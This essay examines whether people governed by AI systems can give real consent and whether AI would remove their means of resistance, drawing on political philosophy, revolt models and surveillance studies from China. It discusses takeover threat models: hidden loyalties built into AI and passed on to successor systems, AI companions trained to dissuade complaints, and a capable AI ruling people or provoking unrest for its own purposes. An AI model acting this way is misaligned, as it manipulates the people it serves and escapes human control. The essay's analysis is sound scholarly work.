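Suppose Ruth, the warehouse packer, has a granddaughter called Ada. AI systems choose Ada's school, assign her work and settle her disputes. They treat her well, and she has never known anything else. Every country runs the same systems, so she can't leave. When a friend asks her in private whether she would change anything, she truthfully says no.

One reason to treat Ada's contentment as consent is that she knows her own life better than any critic does. Her upbringing shaped what she wants, but that is true of everyone. Most people who support democracy grew up in one, and we don't usually dismiss their support for that reason. John Locke argued in 1689 that people tacitly consent to a government by enjoying its benefits, even if they only travel on its roads, and Ada receives many more benefits than that. Anyone who overrules her also has to decide what she really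 wants, and rulers who claimed to know this about their subjects have often treated them terribly.

David Hume answered Locke in 1748 with the example of a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. He can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning, so staying aboard doesn't mean he agrees to obey the captain. A person has to give consent, and it counts only if she could have refused. Nobody asked Ada, and a refusal would have changed nothing. A surgeon who operates without asking the patient does wrong even if the patient is delighted with the operation. Ada lives as she likes only because the systems allow it, just as Pettit's slave does only because his kindly master allows it.

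Hume has the better argument, but it also applies to democracies. Few of their citizens ever agreed to be governed, and many couldn't afford to emigrate. They can, however, vote a government out, which Ada can't do. Her contentment is good evidence that her life is going well, but very weak evidence that anyone has the right to rule her. It is also a reason to oppose rebels who would wreck her life to free her.

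### Adjustment or manufactured agreement

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's belief in a power's legitimacy can't help to justify that power if the power itself produced the belief. Applying this principle needs care, because every state runs schools, which shape what people believe. A useful version is to ask what Ada would think if she learned how she had formed her opinion. A man who has got used to cold winters isn't upset to learn that this is why he no longer minds them. But Ada might be very upset to learn that the systems had hidden other people's complaints from her, or had trained her AI companion to talk her out of her own.

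Elster suggested watching whether people's preferences change when their options do. Someone who prefers the city while living there, and the country after moving there, is adapting to wherever he is. If he has tried both and still prefers one, he has probably learned something about himself. Ada could spend a year in a district that governed itself and then choose. The Amish come a little closer to offering this kind of choice than her rulers do, since adults decide whether to be baptised. But a young person who declines may be going against almost everyone he knows.

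Neither method would work if the conditioning were thorough enough. Huxley's citizens might hear how the state had conditioned them and not mind, and Williamson's humanoids remove the memory of having objected. In such cases, investigating the rulers is more useful than questioning the subjects. An investigator could check whether the rulers hide information, punish critics or train AI companions to discourage complaints. The apps that made people feel guilty for saying goodbye would fail that inspection, even if their users said they were happy.

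## Would AI take away the means of resistance?

If Ada changed her mind about the systems that run her life, she could stop working, but the systems might not need her work. Her grandmother's strike threatened the warehouse because it needed people to pack the boxes. In many successful revolts, rulers gave way when workers, soldiers or officials stopped cooperating. If AI replaced all these people, a population could be angry and united but no longer have any labour or cooperation that its rulers needed.

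### Why past revolts might be a poor guide

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Every ruler so far has needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders.
2. People could therefore put pressure on rulers by refusing, and rulers provided schools, rights and votes partly to keep them willing.
3. AI could eventually do the work, produce the taxable income, do the fighting and run the ministries.
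4. A ruler with such AI would lose little if people refused.
5. The same AI would help the ruler to find organisers and stop a protest before it grew.
6. Every revolt on record happened while rulers still needed people, so the record can't show how often people would win once rulers didn't.

If the earlier steps are true, the last one follows. Nobody could then assume Chenoweth's success rates would still apply, though revolt wouldn't be impossible.

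Kulveit and colleagues support the early steps of their argument by citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' taxes and military service. They also point to "rentier states", whose governments get their money from sources such as oil. Such a government doesn't have to persuade many people to pay tax, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the leading families.

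Oil money let the Shah of Iran manage without most taxpayers, but he still needed the workers who pumped the oil. When they went on strike in the autumn of 1978, production fell by more than half within weeks. A ruler living on the profits of AI would likewise need the people who kept the computers running, until machines did that work too.

The argument therefore depends on how completely AI replaces people. If it replaced 95% of workers, the other 5% might be able to stop the whole economy. But a ruler could afford to pay so few people very well and watch them closely. They might also bargain only for themselves, as the registered dockworkers did in 1960.

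### Workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Workers would probably lose power gradually. A union loses bargaining strength once its employer can use AI instead of its members, even if the AI does the work slightly worse, because a strike then costs the employer less. Boycotts would weaken too, since people who earn less have less money to withhold.

Governments would need taxpayers for longer. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models how different amounts of automation would affect public finances in the European Union. In its largest scenario, workers' share of income falls by about 8 to 10 percentage points. That would be a big change, but wages would still make up a large part of the economy, and governments would still want to tax them.

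If wages did collapse, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Soldiers and officials matter most in a crisis, because they can refuse to carry out orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove this obstacle for a small group that wanted to seize power:

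- **Loyalty to one leader.** A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him and not the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into a system, which might then pass them on to the systems it helps to design, including military ones.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

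Davidson and his colleagues worry mainly about people seizing power, but a ruler who already held it could use the same methods against a revolt. They think engineers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and independent inspectors could check it for hidden loyalties. A machine that reliably refused to fire on a peaceful crowd would protect protesters better than a frightened conscript. So automation doesn't have to favour the ruler, but the choice about whom the machines obey is made long before a protest begins.

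### Facial recognition and protest in China

China provides the best evidence on whether surveillance AI already suppresses protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined about 3 million government contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They identified the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies, and found that these agencies bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

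It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this. When there was unrest elsewhere in China, a place's weather, such as thunder or rain, helped predict whether unrest would break out there too. They checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology.

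Where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger, the effect of the weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. An equally large increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by half. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest, and AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought made no clear difference. In a small example of AI replacing the people a ruler relies on, police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs.

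The margin of error on the main estimate runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Places also didn't get the technology at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

Later research supports this. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition, which lets the police find organisers, had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Visible cameras make people careful about where they stand, but cameras by themselves reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some protesters may have moved down the road.

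In Granovetter's example of one hundred people in a square, the riot grows only if a second person is willing to join the first rioter. Police who identify that second person in advance can stop the riot without frightening the other ninety-eight. So police can use surveillance to prevent a riot without making everyone afraid, as long as they identify the few who would act early.

Officials are also under surveillance. Chinese cities employ "grid workers" to watch a set of households and settle disputes. These workers used to be able to skip their rounds, but now they carry phones that track them, and they upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes a study of 51,611 contracts by the sociologist Han Zhang and his team, which found that protests fell in cities that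 began monitoring grid workers. A ruler may therefore not need to replace officials, because software that catches them shirking can make quiet refusal much harder.

Surveillance also has at least two weaknesses, but neither helps an organiser much. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, found that people in China followed the rules more closely after new surveillance arrived, but that the effect faded as they got used to it and revised their view of the risks. People who have stopped worrying about the cameras are still easy to identify. Biometric Update cites a Wired magazine investigation that found evidence of Chinese government employees selling personal information on the black market, but an official who sells data for money may not take risks for a cause.

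Most of the protests in these studies were local events, not attempts to overthrow the government. A system that prevents many small protests might fail against one so large that the police can't arrest everyone they recognise. It might also leave the ruler less well informed, because people who are afraid to protest about unpaid wages don't reveal how angry they are.

### Would a richer elite make revolt worthwhile?

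Acemoglu (2026) explains in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* that people with no vote still have some power because they can riot or revolt. In the model he developed with Robinson, the poor gain by revolting if the rich receive a larger share of income than the fighting would destroy. AI could make revolt more attractive by increasing the share that goes to the rich, but it could also deter it by making the fighting more destructive or reducing the poor's chance of winning.

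*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that workers' share of income in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Since a small part of the population owns most of the capital, such a fall usually means more inequality.

In the earlier example of a society with 10 rich and 90 poor people, the rich received 40% of the $9,000 income. A successful revolt that destroyed 30% of the economy would have raised each poor person's income from $60 to $70. If AI raises the rich's share to 50%, each poor person has $50, and the gain from the same revolt doubles from $10 to $20.

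That assumes the poor always win. Suppose instead that they win with probability p, and that a failed revolt halves their income through fines, prison and lost work. As before, θ is the rich's share of income and μ is the share of the economy that a successful revolt destroys. On average, the poor gain by revolting if

p(1 − μ) + (1 − p)(1 − θ)/2 > 1 − θ

The left side is the share of the original income they can expect after a revolt, and the right side is the share they have now. The table shows how likely victory has to be before they can expect a larger share from revolting than they have now.

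| Rich's share of income | Each poor person's income | Chance of winning needed if a revolt destroys 30% | Chance needed if it destroys 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $60 | 75% | Never pays |
| 50% | $50 | 56% | Never pays |
| 70% | $30 | 27% | 60% |
| 90% | $10 | 8% | 14% |

Fewer than 34% of unarmed campaigns have succeeded since 2010. If the poor had a 34% chance of success and a revolt would destroy 30% of the economy, they would lose on average if the rich took half of all income, but gain if the rich took 70%. Surveillance reduced weather-driven unrest in China by a quarter. If it cut the poor's chance of success by the same proportion, to about 26%, they would narrowly lose on average even if the rich took 70%. This is only an illustration, because preventing a protest isn't the same as defeating a revolution, but it shows that fairly modest surveillance could offset a very large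 rise in inequality.

AI would probably also increase the damage done by a revolt. If AI ran the power grid, the hospitals and the food supply, a general stoppage would hurt the people who took part in it, as a long blockade would have hurt the rebels in Vonnegut's Ilium. At 60% destruction, a revolt can make the rebels richer only if the rich take more than 60% of all income.

Inequality can increase the incentive to revolt only so far, because the rich can't take more than 100%, but repression can reduce the chance of winning to almost zero. With 30% destruction, a ruler facing a 34% chance of defeat has to leave each poor person about $36 to make revolt not worth the risk. At a 10% chance, $13 is enough, and at 1%, $1.39 is enough. So inequality has the stronger effect while the poor keep a reasonable chance of winning, but repression does if AI can nearly eliminate that chance.

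Economic growth may make people less willing to revolt, an effect the formula leaves out. If AI tripled total income to $27,000 and the rich took 70% of it, each poor person would have $90, more than the original $60. The required chance of victory would still be 27%, because the prize would have tripled too. But people with $90 may be less willing to gamble it than people with $30. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that more automation would raise average wages in the United States even while workers' share fell, so people could become both better off and more unequal.

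All these figures are for the poor as a group, so free riding makes the real obstacles to revolt larger than the table suggests.

### Could the backlash come first?

Jedlička objects to the lack of opposition in the gradual scenarios. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly anything that would slow the process. They also mostly assume that an AI-assisted security force would hold off a revolution. Jedlička thinks attempts at serious revolt are likely before that point.

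He calls one possible outcome a "social singularity". A "technological singularity" usually means a point at which machines become so capable that change becomes extremely fast and hard to predict. A social singularity happens when people expect that point to come and react strongly enough to change how AI develops, which can happen before such machines exist. For example, voters who feared an automated army might elect a government that banned one while the state still needed soldiers. The ban could stop the fourth step of the argument from ever becoming true.

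Something like this has happened on a small scale. Some American local governments have temporarily barred new data centres before anyone proposed one in their area. Jedlička also notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers were. Hollywood's screenwriters won rules on AI while studios still needed them to write.

His historical evidence is weaker. He cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters, who show that people may rise against machines but not that they can hold them back for long. He accepts that the direct impact of these revolts was often brief. He also concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. A government frightened by an early revolt against AI, for example, might buy more surveillance, as Chinese police did after local unrest.

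Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on people being passive, either. Even if millions objected, they argue, objections would carry less weight once institutions no longer relied on people. Jedlička's criticism makes it less certain that a society would reach that stage, but it doesn't show what people could do if it did. He allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, but the unrest might then come too late.

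He has a better reply to their claim that the loss would be "global and permanent". Europe, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI may spread through them at different speeds, and people in one country could see what went wrong in another. But a government that kept human soldiers while its rivals automated might fear losing a war, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that fear to push governments into following one another.

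### What rulers would still need

AI adoption may be slow. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Daron Acemoglu saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding and thought customer service employment had barely changed. If he is right, most workers will keep their bargaining power for some time. But police and armies don't buy technology the way an insurance company does, and Chinese police were buying facial recognition years ago. Slow change can also make opposition less likely, as it probably did among AT&T's operators.

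AI also needs electricity, cooling, buildings and advanced chips, and for now people make, install and repair most of them. Electricians and engineers could have some of the power that oil workers had in Iran. They would lose it if robots learned to do their jobs. They also might not want to use it, because a shutdown meant as a protest against the owners of AI could harm other people, such as patients in a hospital that depends on it.

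A ruler who gets rid of human helpers may have new people to fear. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that AI gives a state more power but makes its leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Rulers have often protected themselves from coups by dividing their armed forces so that no single general commands them all. A country could divide control over its AI in the same way, but this helps only if no single group can block every way of regaining control. If the army and the police use software from different companies that both rely on one supplier, that supplier may be able to disable both.

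Rivalry among the powerful can give ordinary people an opening, because each side may want their support, but it doesn't guarantee that either side will share power with them. In the model in *Polarization by Design* (2025), cheap AI persuasion leads a single ruling elite to divide the public, since opinion in a divided society is easier to shift later. Competing elites may instead build agreement to stop their rivals from changing people's minds. In both cases, elites shape public opinion for their own benefit.

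Autocrats may also lose control of their AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because threats of punishment don't work on software and because automation will leave more citizens unemployed and angry. Unemployed citizens have a stronger motive to revolt, but the argument doesn't show how they would win. People also might not benefit if the ruler's AI stopped obeying him, since the AI might rule them instead.

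Opponents can use AI as well. It can translate leaflets, explain the law and help a small group do the work of a large office. In Hackenburg's experiments, it also persuaded sympathisers to sign petitions. Whether AI helps opponents more than it helps the police depends partly on who controls access. A government can't easily switch off capable models that everyone can run at home, but if a few companies run all the best models, officials can demand that the companies block dissidents or hand over their conversations.

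### The answer depends on who rules

If people rule through AI, their opponents keep the most options. Opponents can identify the rulers, who may quarrel and still need people to supply and maintain their systems. A business owner or a minister can change sides, as some did in South Africa. But those options shrink quickly if one leader controls an automated army and police force, because machines have no relatives among the protesters and so lack one reason soldiers and police might refuse orders. That leader would also have few people to check the AI, so he might lose power to it without noticing.

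If people lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it, force may play little part. Parliament could still meet, and nobody may ever order a machine to fire on a crowd. But a ministry that took decisions back from AI might become slower and more expensive, and its staff might no longer know how to make those decisions. Overthrowing the minister wouldn't solve this, because the next one would have the same problem. People would have to rebuild the authority and skills that officials had lost, perhaps by requiring a named person who understands each decision and can reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process. That doesn't prove it can't be stopped, but people who wanted to resist would need to know what to demand as well as how to apply pressure.

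If AI systems themselves rule and are far more capable than any human, people would lose nearly all the usual means of resistance. A general's defection, for example, would matter only if the AI relied on generals. Jedlička suggests that such an AI might be able to predict unrest, or even provoke it for its own purposes. At first it might still need people to build and repair things, which would let them bargain with it. Once it no longer needed them, how it treated them would depend on its goals. People would have more room to resist a less capable AI, or several that competed.

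### Is there a deadline?

Many of these arguments suggest that people can resist effectively only while they are still needed, as Sedaka's women were until farmers began to scatter seed. Early choices can also be hard to reverse. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails, which Parliament settled for Britain in 1846. Replacing a country's track later would have cost far more than choosing a different width at the start.

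Norway's experience suggests that democratic institutions can survive when a government becomes less dependent on its citizens, even if that dependence helped create them. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and its citizens kept control of the government and the money. Many states that found oil under a king or a dictator remained autocracies. But Norwegians still worked, paid taxes and served in the army, so their case doesn't show that a democracy could survive if its government needed none of these things.

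Acemoglu and Robinson's *Theory of Political Transitions* also discusses the problem that rulers can break their promises once the threat of revolt has passed. If AI removed that threat for good, a promise of a generous income would be worth very little. Even the vote might not be enough, because a ruler whose soldiers and officials were all machines could cancel an election without needing anyone's help. Before that happened, people would need to win control over whom those machines obey, and that control would have to be divided so that no single person could take it back.

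The word "only" is still too strong. Nobody knows when rulers would stop needing people, and it would probably happen at different times for clerks, soldiers and electricians. Technology can also create new kinds of dependence. Shipping containers eliminated many dock jobs but let a few crane drivers stop a port. Late resistance might still succeed if the rulers quarrelled or their systems failed. The claim is most convincing for a superintelligent AI that no longer needs people, and least convincing where elected governments still have the authority to take decisions back.

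Early resistance faces Butler's problem of timing, because people have little reason to act while the machines are weak. Only a minority may care enough to take part, and if the danger never arrives, they will have given up useful technology for nothing. They can reduce that risk by choosing measures that would be worth having anyway, such as a right to appeal to a human or a ban on military systems under one person's control.

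Belief in a deadline can also be dangerous. It leads de Garis's Terrans to strike first, and Kaczynski also argued that sooner was better. But people who still have power because others need them can use it through strikes, lawsuits and elections, and violence could lose them the public support that makes those methods work. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, propose a lawful form of early resistance. They want American law to recognise a right to refuse algorithmic systems that intrude on a person's conscience, and to let bodies such as tribal governments and tenants' councils reject such systems in their own areas. A person could invoke the right once a system posed a credible threat, before it had harmed her. Courts would have to enforce this right, so people would need to establish it while judges could still overrule algorithmic decisions.
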